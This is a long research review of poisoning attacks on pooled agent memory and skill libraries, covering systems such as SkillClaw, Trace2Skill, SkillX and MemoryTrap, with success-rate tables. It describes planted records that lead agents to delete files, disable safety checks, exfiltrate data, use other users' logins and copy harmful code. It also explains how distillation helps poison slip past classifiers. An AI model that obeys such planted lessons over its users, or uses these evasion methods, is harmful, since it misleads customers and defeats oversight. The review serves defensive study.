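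The attack succeeded in 546 of 600 trials, or 91%. It succeeded in 70 of 100 trials with GPT-5.4, 87 with MiniMax-M2.5, 94 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 95 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and all 100 with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. GPT-5.4 mainly resisted one behaviour, the change of package source, which it wrote into the skill in only 7 of 25 trials. In a separate test, four models had to create a skill from scratch, and the attacker's intended behaviour entered it in 490 of 600 trials.

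On Trace2Skill, attacks with three planted records out of 30 succeeded in 369 of 600 trials, or 61.5%. Here the planted records were runs that appeared to have failed because the behaviour was missing. The success rate was 83% for deleting files but only 19% for turning off safety checks, which had been the most successful behaviour on SkillClaw. Chen and colleagues suggest that the failure analyst looks for whatever would have made the task work, and that turning off a check rarely looks like the fix.

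Merging edits in groups may also help. As an invented example, suppose Trace2Skill randomly sorts 30 proposed edits, three of them planted, into three groups of ten. There is about a 25% chance that the planted edits all land in different groups, where each looks like a one-off next to nine honest edits.

### Does the count matter more than the share?

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted records and the size of the batch on SkillClaw, using one strong model.

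| Planted records | Batch size | Poisoning ratio (%) | Trials in which the behaviour entered the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 of 5 |

One record in 30 is nearly the same ratio as three in 100, but the success rate was 20% with one record and 88% with three. With 25 trials each, the 95% confidence intervals are well apart, at roughly 9–39% and 70–96%. With the count fixed at three, cutting the ratio from 30% to 3% lowered the success rate only from 100% to 88%, a drop small enough to be chance.

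The 0 of 5 result for one record in 100 is weak evidence about the effect of dilution. If the true success rate were still 20%, as with one record in 30, all five trials would fail about a third of the time.

The evolver uses repetition to distinguish a lesson from an accident. A single odd session could have many causes, but two sessions on different tasks that point to the same step look like a pattern. The other 28 sessions count against that pattern only if they involve the same step. In this experiment they were ordinary spreadsheet sessions, which probably neither used the planted behaviour nor contradicted it. The evolver does not decide by majority vote, which would have excluded the behaviour because most of the 30 records did not support it.

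The results therefore support the claim that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the batch, but only for batches of 10 to 100 records in which the honest records don't address the planted behaviour. Chen and colleagues did not test batches in which honest records showed that the behaviour was wrong. They also did not test thousands of records, which would not fit in one context window, so the system would have to sample or summarise them first. Three poisoned records might then be lost, or an early summary might preserve them as a pattern.

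SkillClaw groups sessions by skill, so its batches are smaller than the size of the customer base suggests. A vendor may collect a million sessions a day, but if only 60 of them used the skill for a particular tax service, the attacker's three records are 5% of what the evolver reads about that skill. One customer could easily produce three sessions. Neither system checked whether the planted records came from different people, though Chen and colleagues piloted such a check.

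### How far the evidence reaches

The 91% measures P(entry), not harm, and covers only one spreadsheet skill. Each trial ended after a single update, so later updates might have removed or reinforced the behaviour.

Two of SkillClaw's optional checks were off, one that judges the quality of each session and one that tests a new skill before the system publishes it. Turning them on might lower the attack's success rate, but both test for poor work, not untrustworthy sources. Chen and colleagues found that one poisoned skill was still useful for ordinary spreadsheet tasks. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B fully solved 20% of 100 tasks with it, compared with 18% without a skill. They did not compare it with the clean skill it would have replaced, which is what SkillClaw's nightly test does.

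Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) got very different results in a small replication. In *SkillPoison*, they tried PoisonedEvolution nine times on Trace2Skill and nine times on AutoSkill, a system that builds skills from a user's dialogues. The complete behaviour never entered a skill, and Trace2Skill's analysis rejected all nine attempts. Eighteen attempts are few compared with Chen and colleagues' 1,200, but they suggest that the success rate depends heavily on how the attack is set up. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to promote a plausible shortcut, it succeeded on up to 94% of test questions.

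### Poison that is harder to spot after distillation

Some systems, such as SkillX, build skills from single trajectories and so don't require repetition. In tests reported in *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), SkillX produced skills from essentially all 65 poisoned trajectories. Each presented a harmful action, such as moving data to an outside account, as part of a job that looked legitimate.

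Ying and colleagues then asked a language model whether the material was malicious, before and after distillation. It flagged 98.5% of the raw trajectories but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX made from them. With a second system, Anything2Skill, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. Anything2Skill rejected all 65 trajectories that described the harmful action openly, but it made skills from 27 of the 65 that disguised it.

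Part of the drop for SkillX may come from how Ying and colleagues counted. The 65 trajectories became 264 skills, about four each, and some may have contained only the harmless parts of the job. Anything2Skill made about one skill per trajectory, so its smaller drop is probably a better guide to how much distillation hides. The skills' reassuring names and descriptions clearly had some effect. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 37% when it saw only the content and 10% when it also saw the name and description. A vendor that scans only finished skills may therefore miss what a scan of the raw records would catch.

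Ying and colleagues came closer to measuring harm than Chen and colleagues did, by checking whether SkillX selected the poisoned skills in later tasks. On 18 of 32 tasks related to the attack and 3 of 15 unrelated tasks, it chose a skill that the pattern matcher or the judge flagged as a violation. But 305 of the 356 skills in that library were poisoned, far more than one customer could expect to poison. All of these results come from a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was also the judge.

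### Does admitting only successful work keep poison out?

A vendor might try to keep bad lessons out by learning only from work that succeeded, but failures also contain useful lessons. In four spreadsheet comparisons by Ni and colleagues, skills distilled from successes alone scored 1.5 to 7.7 points lower on average than skills distilled from both successes and failures.

The filter also does nothing against PoisonedEvolution on SkillClaw, because the planted sessions all ended in success. In MINJA's shopping experiment, the attacker decided which of their own runs counted as successful. A stricter filter would check the outcome against a known correct answer, so that the contributor couldn't decide what counts as success.

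In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested an attack on that stricter filter. Three agents debate a multiple-choice question over two rounds and then vote. If the team's answer is correct, the system saves the whole discussion. It later shows the team the three saved discussions that best match a new question. One agent is malicious. It helps the team answer an early question correctly but slips a false claim about a later question into the discussion, so the false claim is saved too.

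Ahn and Chang used 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects where step-by-step reasoning helps, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA covers medical exams. The attack succeeded if the team gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right. These are the success rates with GPT-5.4-nano, in percent.

| How the false claim reaches the team | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
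|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker states it in the debate, with nothing planted in memory | 3.6 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
| From memory, with no attacker in the debate | 22.9 | 60.2 | 49.3 |
| From memory, and the attacker points to it in the debate | 32.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

The middle row is closest to a customer pool, where the attacker plants a record and is absent when someone else's agent reads it. The filter stopped almost nothing, and at least one discussion containing the false claim entered memory in at least 98.5% of cases. The team resisted best on MMLU-Pro, where agents could often work out the answer for themselves. On Gemma 4 31B, the attack succeeded 49% to 65% of the time from memory alone, but almost never when an agent simply stated the same claim.

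G-Memory, a system that organises past discussions and extracts general insights from them, reduced the rates for the full attack on GPT-5.4-nano to between 22% and 40%. Much of the improvement came from retrieving the planted discussions less often. Ahn and Chang also had a separate model audit the discussions afterwards. If every flagged attack counts as a failure, the rates in the bottom row of the table fall to 15.7%, 45.8% and 67.2%. The auditor did worst on medical questions, where it flagged a planted discussion in only 3% of cases, probably because it could not easily tell that the claims were false.

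The attacker in this study had several advantages. They knew the target question in advance and could plant the false claim in up to three of only ten earlier discussions. The basic memory also stored full discussions without distilling them, so there was no rewriting step that might have removed the claim.

The attack works because the filter treats everything in a successful discussion as if it had contributed to the success. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer filter. It splits each trajectory into subtasks and uses a model to judge whether the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or something else caused each outcome. Only a successful subtask with a reusable discovery can change a skill. Liu and colleagues report gains of 0.9 to 2.6 points on a benchmark of command-line tasks, but they did not test SkillsVote against an attacker. It would probably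 discard a false claim that played no part in solving the problem. It might do less well against PoisonedEvolution, whose records are designed to make the planted behaviour look like the cause of success.

SkillPoison goes further, because the behaviour it promotes did work in every record. Zhang and colleagues' attacker chooses successful runs in which a shortcut gave the right answer by chance, then attaches notes attributing the success to the shortcut. The harm comes when the distilled skill recommends the shortcut for tasks where it fails. One of their test tasks is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, and the shortcut is to say yes if the second appears word for word inside the first. That works for "The drivers left and the manager stayed", which implies "The drivers left". It fails for "The manager near the drivers left", which contains the same three words but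 does not imply that the drivers left.

The next table gives attack success rates when the agent used a skill learned from 15 such records. An attack succeeded on a question if the agent answered correctly with a skill built from unmanipulated successes but wrongly with the poisoned skill, and the error showed signs of the shortcut. In PAWS, the agent judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in DS-1000, it writes data-analysis code.

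| Model and system | Sentence inference, HANS (%) | Paraphrase, PAWS (%) | Code, DS-1000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoSkill | 73.7 | 17.9 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Trace2Skill | 71.1 | 95.7 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash, AutoSkill | 84.0 | 64.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash, Trace2Skill | 78.0 | 24.1 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5, AutoSkill | 34.0 | 52.3 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.5, Trace2Skill | 26.6 | 17.2 | 23.8 |

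Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 95.7% is the highest of these 18 results, and most are below 55%. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on every HANS question they used, so agents doing a normal mix of work would make fewer mistakes.

More important for a shared pool, the attacker supplied every record that the skill learned from, so the experiment does not show what would happen if honest customers' records were mixed in. Some of those records would presumably show the shortcut failing. Even with every record poisoned, the number of records mattered. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Trace2Skill, the success rate on PAWS was 23.5% with five records, 73.5% with ten and 95.7% with fifteen.

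Much of the attack's effect also depended on the attached notes. With AutoSkill on HANS, the poisoned skill cut accuracy from 94% to 24%, but without the notes accuracy was 96%. A customer with only ordinary access to the product has no obvious way to attach notes to a record, although a message telling the agent why its work succeeded might have a similar effect. A vendor could refuse such notes and still learn from the successes.

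## Why agents may obey stored lessons over the user

When the charity's agent retrieves a false note about Stripe, its context window holds text from the vendor that built the agent, the charity, and the web shop whose session produced the note. When sources conflict, AI models are trained to favour some over others, and a model identifies the source largely by where the text appears in its input. If a product inserts pooled lessons where text from a more trusted source normally goes, the model can give a stranger's claim more weight than the customer's own words.

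### The instruction hierarchy

A chat model receives its input as a list of messages. Each message has a role, such as "user" or "tool", which the application sets and the model cannot change. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a message's role determines its authority. From highest to lowest, the order is:

1. root rules, which no message can override
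2. system messages, which come from OpenAI
3. developer messages, which come from the company that built the application
4. user messages
5. guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override
6. assistant messages, tool results and quoted text, which have no authority by default

If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one, or the later one if they rank equally. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, also says the model should put higher-authority instructions first. Researchers usually call the developer's message the system prompt.

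Text without authority still counts as information. If a web page contains an order to email someone a file, the model should note the order but not follow it. An agent's own earlier messages also rank last in authority, so a lesson that an agent wrote for itself has none until a product copies it into a higher-ranked message.

Wallace and colleagues formalised this kind of ranking in 2024, according to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well models follow it. The ranking gave researchers a common way to describe prompt injection and jailbreaks as cases where a lower-ranking instruction overrides a higher one. Models learn the ranking in training, and no barrier in the software enforces it, so they sometimes fail to follow it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give a user's request too much weight relative to the system prompt. OpenAI admits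 that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, and researchers are still building training data, such as *IH-Challenge* (2026), to teach models to follow the ranking.

A higher-ranking message can also give authority to text that would otherwise have none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer message includes a customer's saved preferences, with an instruction to use them only for style. The preferences include a thank-you line at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should add the thank-you line but refuse the discount.

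Users can delegate authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding assistant for a new feature presumably wants it to follow the project's instruction file. OpenAI tells the model to consider how much the user knows about and controls such a file. An instruction file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. By that test, a pooled lesson should get little or no trust, because the user did not write it and may not know it exists.

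### Where products insert memory

OpenAI's list has no separate rank for memory, so a stored lesson takes the rank of whatever message carries it.

| Where the product inserts the lesson | Authority compared with the customer's message, by OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|
| Developer message, as plain text | Higher |
| Developer message, in quotation marks or a data format | None, unless the developer delegates some |
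| User message | Equal, and the later message wins |
| Tool result | None, unless the developer or customer delegates some |
| Skill file | Depends on which message carries the file and on what the customer or developer has delegated |

A vendor that builds a pooled-memory product on OpenAI's models is a developer in this scheme. If it pastes lessons into its own message as plain text, a sentence from the web shop outranks the charity's instructions, but the same sentence in quotation marks has no authority.

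Products differ in where they put memory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in Claude Code, its coding agent: instruction files called CLAUDE.md, which people write, and auto memory, which is the agent's own notes. The text of a CLAUDE.md file arrives as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic describes both kinds as context that Claude tries to follow, with no guarantee that it will, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. Auto memory used to rank higher, because in the version that Cisco examined, the first 200 lines of the agent's notes went into the system prompt. Claude Code keeps these notes on one machine and does not pool them.

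GitHub's Copilot puts memories directly into the prompt, while Composio's tool search returns its recommended steps as tool output. Under OpenAI's rules, those steps would have no authority of their own. But an agent that has just searched for a way to do its task will probably follow the steps it finds.

### How a customer's sentence loses its origin

Suppose the owner of the web shop tells the agent, "If Stripe returns 200, the payment went through." In that conversation, the sentence is one user's claim, and the agent can doubt it. When the session ends, a language model summarises the conversation for the pool and writes, "Treat a 200 response from Stripe as a successful payment." The claim has become an instruction, and the summary no longer mentions the owner. Months later, the vendor's software copies the instruction into the developer message for the charity's agent, under a heading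 such as "Lessons from past tasks", so that agent reads the shop owner's claim as the vendor's guidance.

*Is it my preference?* (2026) measured parts of this process by testing how three memory systems handled 125 malicious posts. The systems credited content to the wrong person at rates of 75.7% for A-MEM, 78.1% for Mem0 and 99.0% for Hindsight. To find out why, the researchers added a question about attribution to the prompt that writes the memory. They concluded that the systems had mostly misunderstood who was speaking, rather than understanding correctly but recording it badly.

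An agent's own words can become permissions in its memory. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers fed an agent's log lines back into the history from which a model writes its memory. The model created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines, compared with 4 when the added text was neutral. After three rounds, the agents' rate of legitimate actions was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

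Summaries can also hide signs of harmful content. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries of toxic conversations could pass standard toxicity detectors and still carry the hostile framing into later replies. The skills that SkillX distilled from poisoned trajectories had a similar effect on the model that judged them.

### The Misattribution Gap

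*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) traced planted text in a simulated company from its upload to the point where agents obeyed it. Three agents prepared a report. One looked up policies, one summarised the obligations and one wrote the final text. They shared a store of 90 ordinary policy documents and retrieved three documents per query. The attacker could upload one document, which looked like a compliance policy but led agents to include an identifier, such as a customer's account number, that privacy rules prohibit in such reports.

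Ahad and colleagues tried 70 of these documents and excluded five because the main model, gpt-oss-20b, already included the identifier without them. With 59 of the remaining 65, the model cited the planted text as its authority in its written reasoning and then included the identifier. With the other six, it included the identifier without citing the text. The 65 were limited to documents that changed what the agents wrote, so the 59 of 65 is evidence of why the model complied, not an attack success rate. A better measure of the effect is the share of the three agents that disclosed the identifier. The planted documents raised that share by an average of 69 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b and by 51 to 64 points with four other models.

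Little in the store contradicted the planted documents, since there was no need for any other document to state the opposite. The main model had also drafted most of the candidate documents, which may have made it unusually likely to follow them, but results from the other four models suggest that this was not the main reason agents followed them.

The official tone helped the documents get past the filters. Two safety classifiers, one trained specifically on memory poisoning, flagged none of the 70. When the researchers rewrote five of the documents as blunt orders, these two classifiers each flagged one, and a third flagged four. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier finding that filters built to catch commands miss false statements.

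Ahad and colleagues gave the logs of 64 failures, all caused by planted documents, to three existing methods for finding the cause. One method attributed every failure to the model. Another attributed 32 to memory and 32 to the model, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. A company that relied on the first method to investigate would retrain the model and leave the document in place. The researchers got better results from a more direct test, in which they removed stored entries one at a time and ran the agents again. This identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases, with no false alarms in 14 harmless ones.

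Labels can preserve a record of where text came from if they survive storage. FIDES, an earlier defence, marks outside text as untrusted, but keeps the marks only until the session ends. Ahad and colleagues found that it lost the mark in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. A mark saved with the document lasts longer, but a summary of an untrusted document can still re-enter the store as the company's own text, labelled as trusted. A pool that distils its records produces such summaries all the time.

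### Tests that change the label

If agents trust memory because they don't know where it came from, telling them might help. Argha's *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* reports a test at Arcade.dev, a company that makes tools for agents. Its server put a warning before stored text, saying that another agent had written it and that it might be out of date. This cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. Argha's summary does not define contamination, name the model or give the number of trials. *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain*, an article from AAIF, an industry foundation, calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", which seems fair given how much contamination remained.

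*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents across five models followed confidently worded memories whether the text had a named source, no source or a forged official one. They ignored a passive label. A stronger instruction to distrust memory didn't help them tell good memories from bad either, because they stopped making the decision. The researchers recommend preserving the original uncertainty when the system records a memory, so that "the owner thinks" does not become a plain statement of fact.

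Both results could be right. Arcade.dev's warning gave the agent a reason for doubt before it read the memory, while a label attached to a record may be easier to overlook. The model also matters. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested instructions about reliability at the start of the agent's prompt, using 450 attacks on each of four models. Attack success fell from 42.4% to 18.0% on DeepSeek-R1 but only from 36.9% to 34.2% on Qwen3.5-Plus. A vendor would have to test a warning on the model it uses and retest it after changing models.

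### Tests that change the kind of store

The warning was a small part of Li and colleagues' study of what they call Sleeper Attacks, in which text planted during one task causes harm in a later one. Their benchmark has 1,896 cases with simulated tools. In the first task, a tool returns the attacker's text, which the agent may keep in the conversation history, memory or a skill. The user then makes a harmless request that could trigger the attack. In a comparison condition, the attack has to succeed within a single task.

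Some attacks plant an instruction to do something the user never asked for. A variant makes the agent first ask the user for a missing detail, such as an account name. Other attacks plant a false fact that the agent uses while carrying out the user's request. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deleted a different product because the attacker had supplied the wrong product number. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the specified actions with the specified values. The table shows average success rates across seven models.

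| Where the text was | Planted instruction (%) | Planted instruction that asks for details (%) | False fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, nothing kept | 8.8 | 0.5 | 14.1 |
| Conversation history | 27.0 | 25.7 | 68.9 |
| Memory | 32.4 | 31.5 | 40.7 |
| Skill | 39.2 | 39.0 | 58.8 |

Planted instructions worked best when stored as skills, probably because agents read a skill in order to follow it. False facts worked best in the conversation history, where the agent did not have to save or retrieve anything. But the history lost much of its influence as the conversation went on. When Li and colleagues extended the false-fact test to 20 interactions, success fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for the history and only from 68.5% to 63.1% for skills.

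The study does not cleanly test rank, because each kind of store had its own attack template, and text in memory could fail because the agent never saved it or never looked it up. Save rates do not explain why attacks through skills succeeded more often than attacks through memory, since agents saved the false fact to memory in 70.3% of runs and to a skill in 65.6%. Dividing each success rate by its save rate gives about 58% for a fact saved in memory and 90% for one saved in a skill.

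Models also differed widely in ways the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 never obeyed planted instructions in the conversation history, but it obeyed about 35% of those in memory or a skill. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed 42% of those in the history and none in a skill. A model's resistance to text in one place therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will treat the same text elsewhere.

The attacks also worked outside the simulation. In OpenCode, a coding agent with real file, database and web tools, they succeeded in 40.0% of 150 cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

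### When memory and the user disagree

The user never contradicts a stored lesson in any of these experiments. In the false-fact cases, the user never gives the right product number, so the agent has only the wrong one. The charity's agent would be in the same position if the charity had no view about Stripe.

In MINJA, poisoned records often led the agent to look up a different patient from the one the user had named. Stored examples can evidently override an explicit detail in a request. ShareMem's agents made a milder mistake of this kind, without an attacker, when they applied other users' preferences. Neither study tested what happens when the user notices the mistake and objects. A direct test would put the same false lesson, worded identically, in the system prompt, a user message, a tool result and a skill in turn, while the user insisted on the truth.

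### MemoryTrap and planted recommendations

The best-documented attack on memory placement is MemoryTrap, the name OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* gives to Cisco's work on Claude Code. The user asked the agent to set up a software project and approved installing its packages. One package contained code that rewrote the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. In the first test, the planted memory contained an instruction to begin each reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude did so every time. The researchers then planted bad security advice as if it were a project requirement. When asked where to keep a secret key, the agent recommended a source file that other people with access to the code could read, and gave no warning.

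Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem but does not report repeating the test, so the disclosure does not show how much of the agent's obedience came from having the memories in the system prompt. Anthropic also told Cisco that users, and any scripts running under their accounts, may change the agent's memory, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. Unlike an ordinary customer of a pooled service, the attacker in this case could run code on the victim's machine.

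Companies have also tried to influence assistants' memory for commercial gain. According to Ahad and colleagues, Microsoft's Defender security team reported in February 2026 that it had found 31 companies in 14 industries trying, over 60 days, to plant recommendations in the memories AI assistants keep for individual users. Their paper later contradicts this by describing the 31 companies as victims. The count of companies does not show how many assistants later gave biased advice.

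None of these public cases shows a poisoned lesson passing through a vendor's pool from one customer to another. Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, said in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that a single poisoned memory could spread across users, but Cisco's demonstration took place on one machine. The closest live example is MURMUR's attack on Continua and ElizaOS, which crossed between accounts that the researchers controlled. The lack of a known incident is only weak reassurance, because the charity would see its own agent make a mistake, and nothing in the conversation would point to the web shop.

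### The case for trusting memory

An agent that always believed the user over the pool would lose much of the benefit of pooling. Suppose the charity's developer says that a 200 response from Stripe always means success, but the pool contains a correct note to the contrary. If the agent believed the developer, it would reproduce the bug that the note was meant to prevent.

This disagreement is about a fact, so the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions, does not settle it. The charity has the authority to decide what its agent builds, but it could still be wrong about Stripe. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to ask before taking an action with serious consequences if the user may have made an error, and lets it push back politely while respecting the user's final decision.

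Several independent reports can also be much better evidence than one person's belief. As an invented example, suppose that any customer who reports how Stripe behaves is right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the agent starts with no view either way. Each report then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, in favour of whatever it supports. If five customers confirm the note and the charity's developer disagrees, the odds that the note is right are

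4⁵ / 4 = 256 to 1

If all five confirmations repeat one customer's session, they count as a single report, and the note's odds fall to 4 to 4, or even. If an attacker wrote all five, they count for nothing, and the developer's statement leaves the odds at 1 to 4. The agent sees five confirmations in both cases.

*Manufactured Confidence* concludes that no single memory should be enough to decide an action, and that a second source can restore the agent's judgement when it has missed a memory's uncertainty. For the charity, the second source could be a test payment that Stripe is certain to refuse. The agent could show the developer Stripe's reply before writing the checkout code.

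## How bad entries spread without further attack

Something an agent correctly learns from one customer can be wrong for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination. In its example, several users share an agent that answers questions about patient records. The first user asks for the number of patients last year. The agent takes this to mean the calendar year and correctly answers zero. The second user asks the same question but specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers two and saves the exchange. When a third user asks about last year without defining it, the agent applies the second user's definition and wrongly answers two. The third user has no obvious reason to doubt the figure.

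### Honest conventions in the wrong hands

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions like this one. Some redefined a term, others changed the form of an answer (such as rounding a cost to the nearest dollar), and the rest changed the method (such as counting each patient only once). They tested the conventions with GPT-4o on two kinds of shared state. The first was the shared memory of EHRAgent, a medical agent that writes database code and stores past questions with the code that answered them. The second was the shared conversation in MURMUR's Slack test.

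The table shows how often a convention spoiled a later user's result. The first figure in each cell is for records saved unchanged, and the second is for records that a language model rewrote before saving.

| Data | Redefined term (%) | Form of answer (%) | Method (%) | All conventions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, medical | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| eICU, medical | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
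| Slack | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

The overall rates without rewriting, 57% to 71%, are high partly because of how the study was designed. Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would mislead someone, paired them with related tasks, and kept only tasks that the agent got right without the convention. The medical agent retrieved four records each time from a memory of only five. The figures therefore estimate the chance of harm once a convention is in memory and a closely related task comes up, which may be rare in a large pool.

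When contamination occurred, users often had no way to notice it. On eICU, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failed runs gave no answer, so users could at least see that something had gone wrong.

The rewriting step keeps the core task and the facts, and removes personal preferences, local definitions and formatting requests. If the model cannot separate what to keep from what to remove, the system saves nothing. Rewriting worked well on Slack, where the shared state was only conversation, but less well on the medical data because it cleaned the saved question and left the convention in the saved code.

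In one case, a user asked for the size of the change in a patient's respiration, regardless of direction. The agent's code instead subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The rewriter removed the request for the size of the change but kept the code. When a later user simply asked how respiration had changed, the agent reused the code and answered 26 instead of −1.

A check on the code itself might catch a rounding convention, which is usually a single function call. A convention about method can shape the whole query, so there may be no single line to remove. The agent also copied saved code more often on MIMIC-III, whose tables are harder to query from scratch. Yang and colleagues think this copying is why rewriting helped less there. Shared skills that contain scripts would presumably have the same problem.

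Another approach is to keep such details out of the shared lesson from the start. In ShareMem, Hu and colleagues told the model writing the shared experiences to replace one user's specific values with a reminder of which preference to look up. In the hospital example, the lesson would tell the agent to check the current user's own memory for how that user defines "last year".

### Other people's passwords

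Newer models often ignore a record that belongs to someone else. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting 763 logins into one shared memory for AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. Each search returned five notes, and for 84.7% of the apps that a task required, those notes included another user's login. Yet DeepSeek Flash entered another person's account in none of 60 tasks when the notes described past sessions, and in three of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 tasks.

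Misuse was common when the only login in memory for an app belonged to someone else but was worded as the user's own record. In that situation, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. They changed something in the other person's account in 4 to 15 of those runs. When the user's own login was also in memory, misuse fell from 31 runs to one with DeepSeek and from 31 to none with Sonnet. One relevant correct record gave a lot of protection, as with the genuine records about MINJA's victim.

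Naming the owner in each note also reduced misuse, from 92 runs to one across 305 pairs of otherwise identical runs. But much of the misuse returned when the note named the wrong owner, so the name has to come from the login system, not from a model's summary of the conversation.

In 29 runs, the agent used another person's account and still passed the benchmark's official check. A memory system that keeps only successful runs would have saved all 29 as good examples.

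### How a bad lesson produces its own evidence

Once a bad lesson influences an agent's work, the record of that work can go back into the pool and seem to support the lesson. In a hypothetical example, an honest mistake leaves one false note in the pool, which says that a 200 response from Stripe always means the payment went through. In the first month, customers bring 100 Stripe tasks, and agents follow the note in 20 of them. Stripe refuses a request in two of those sessions, and the other 18 end without a visible problem. The system saves all 20, so the pool now holds 18 records that seem to support the note.

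The pool now has more records that contain the claim, so more searches find it. In the second month, 40 out of 100 agents follow it, and 36 of those have no visible problem. A model that distils lessons from the pool would find 60 sessions that relied on the claim, 54 of them apparently successful. All 60 trace back to one customer's mistake, so their number is not evidence for the claim. The 90% success rate is not evidence either, because those 54 sessions would have gone just as well with a correct note.

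*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of loop in three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. The agents used past runs as worked examples, and the more closely a new task resembled an old one, the more closely they copied the old output. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for what to save.

| Agent | Nothing new | Every run | Runs a language model approves | Runs that match the known answer |
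|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 16.9 | 13.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| Driving plans | 40.5 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 50.9 |
| Network attack detection | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was never better than saving nothing, and for two of the agents it was clearly worse. To test whether copied errors were the cause, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the saved plans with correct ones, and it immediately did better. Under the two looser rules, the gap between the normal agent and the corrected one widened as the runs went on, as expected if copied errors lead to more errors. The strictest rule made copying useful, because good runs became examples for further good runs. However, that rule relied on known answers, which a vendor rarely has.

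The same loop can operate through lessons distilled from past runs. A faulty rule can shape a run, and a model that later studies that run can write the same fault into a new rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Deleting the first rule leaves both the run and the new rule in place.

One experiment compared two versions of an agent that writes itself guidance from past runs before each task. One version discarded the guidance afterwards, and the other saved it for reuse. After ten rounds of learning, Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7% of simulated household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it. On online shopping tasks, the rates were 46.3% and 34.0%. Saving guidance lowered the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next's rates by only 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively.

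Saved guidance could also do worse because it fits the next task less well than fresh guidance does. Wang and colleagues found that faulty rules tended to follow earlier faulty ones, but they describe this only as consistent with error reproduction. Their remedy, having the agent write fresh guidance for every task, would also be awkward for a vendor with pooled memory, because the agent would have to read other customers' raw records.

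### EvoMAL: agents that copy a bad skill into new ones

A bad entry can also multiply without distillation. Some coding agents write a new skill for each task, using the skills they retrieve as templates. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted eight harmful skills in a library of 232 ordinary ones. Each planted skill described its harmful code as a standard part of any skill. The agents could read the retrieved skills but not run them, so the harmful code could run only if an agent copied it into a new skill.

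Wu and colleagues planted harmful skills in a library and tested six models on 153 tasks based on real GitHub issues. Depending on the model, agents copied the harmful code into new skills on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. This added 31 to 64 harmful skills, leaving the libraries with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many as had been planted. The agents were instructed to write a tool for every task, which gave the harmful code many chances to spread. They also searched the original library on every task, so the increase reflects copies of the planted skills and doesn't show that those copies produced further copies.

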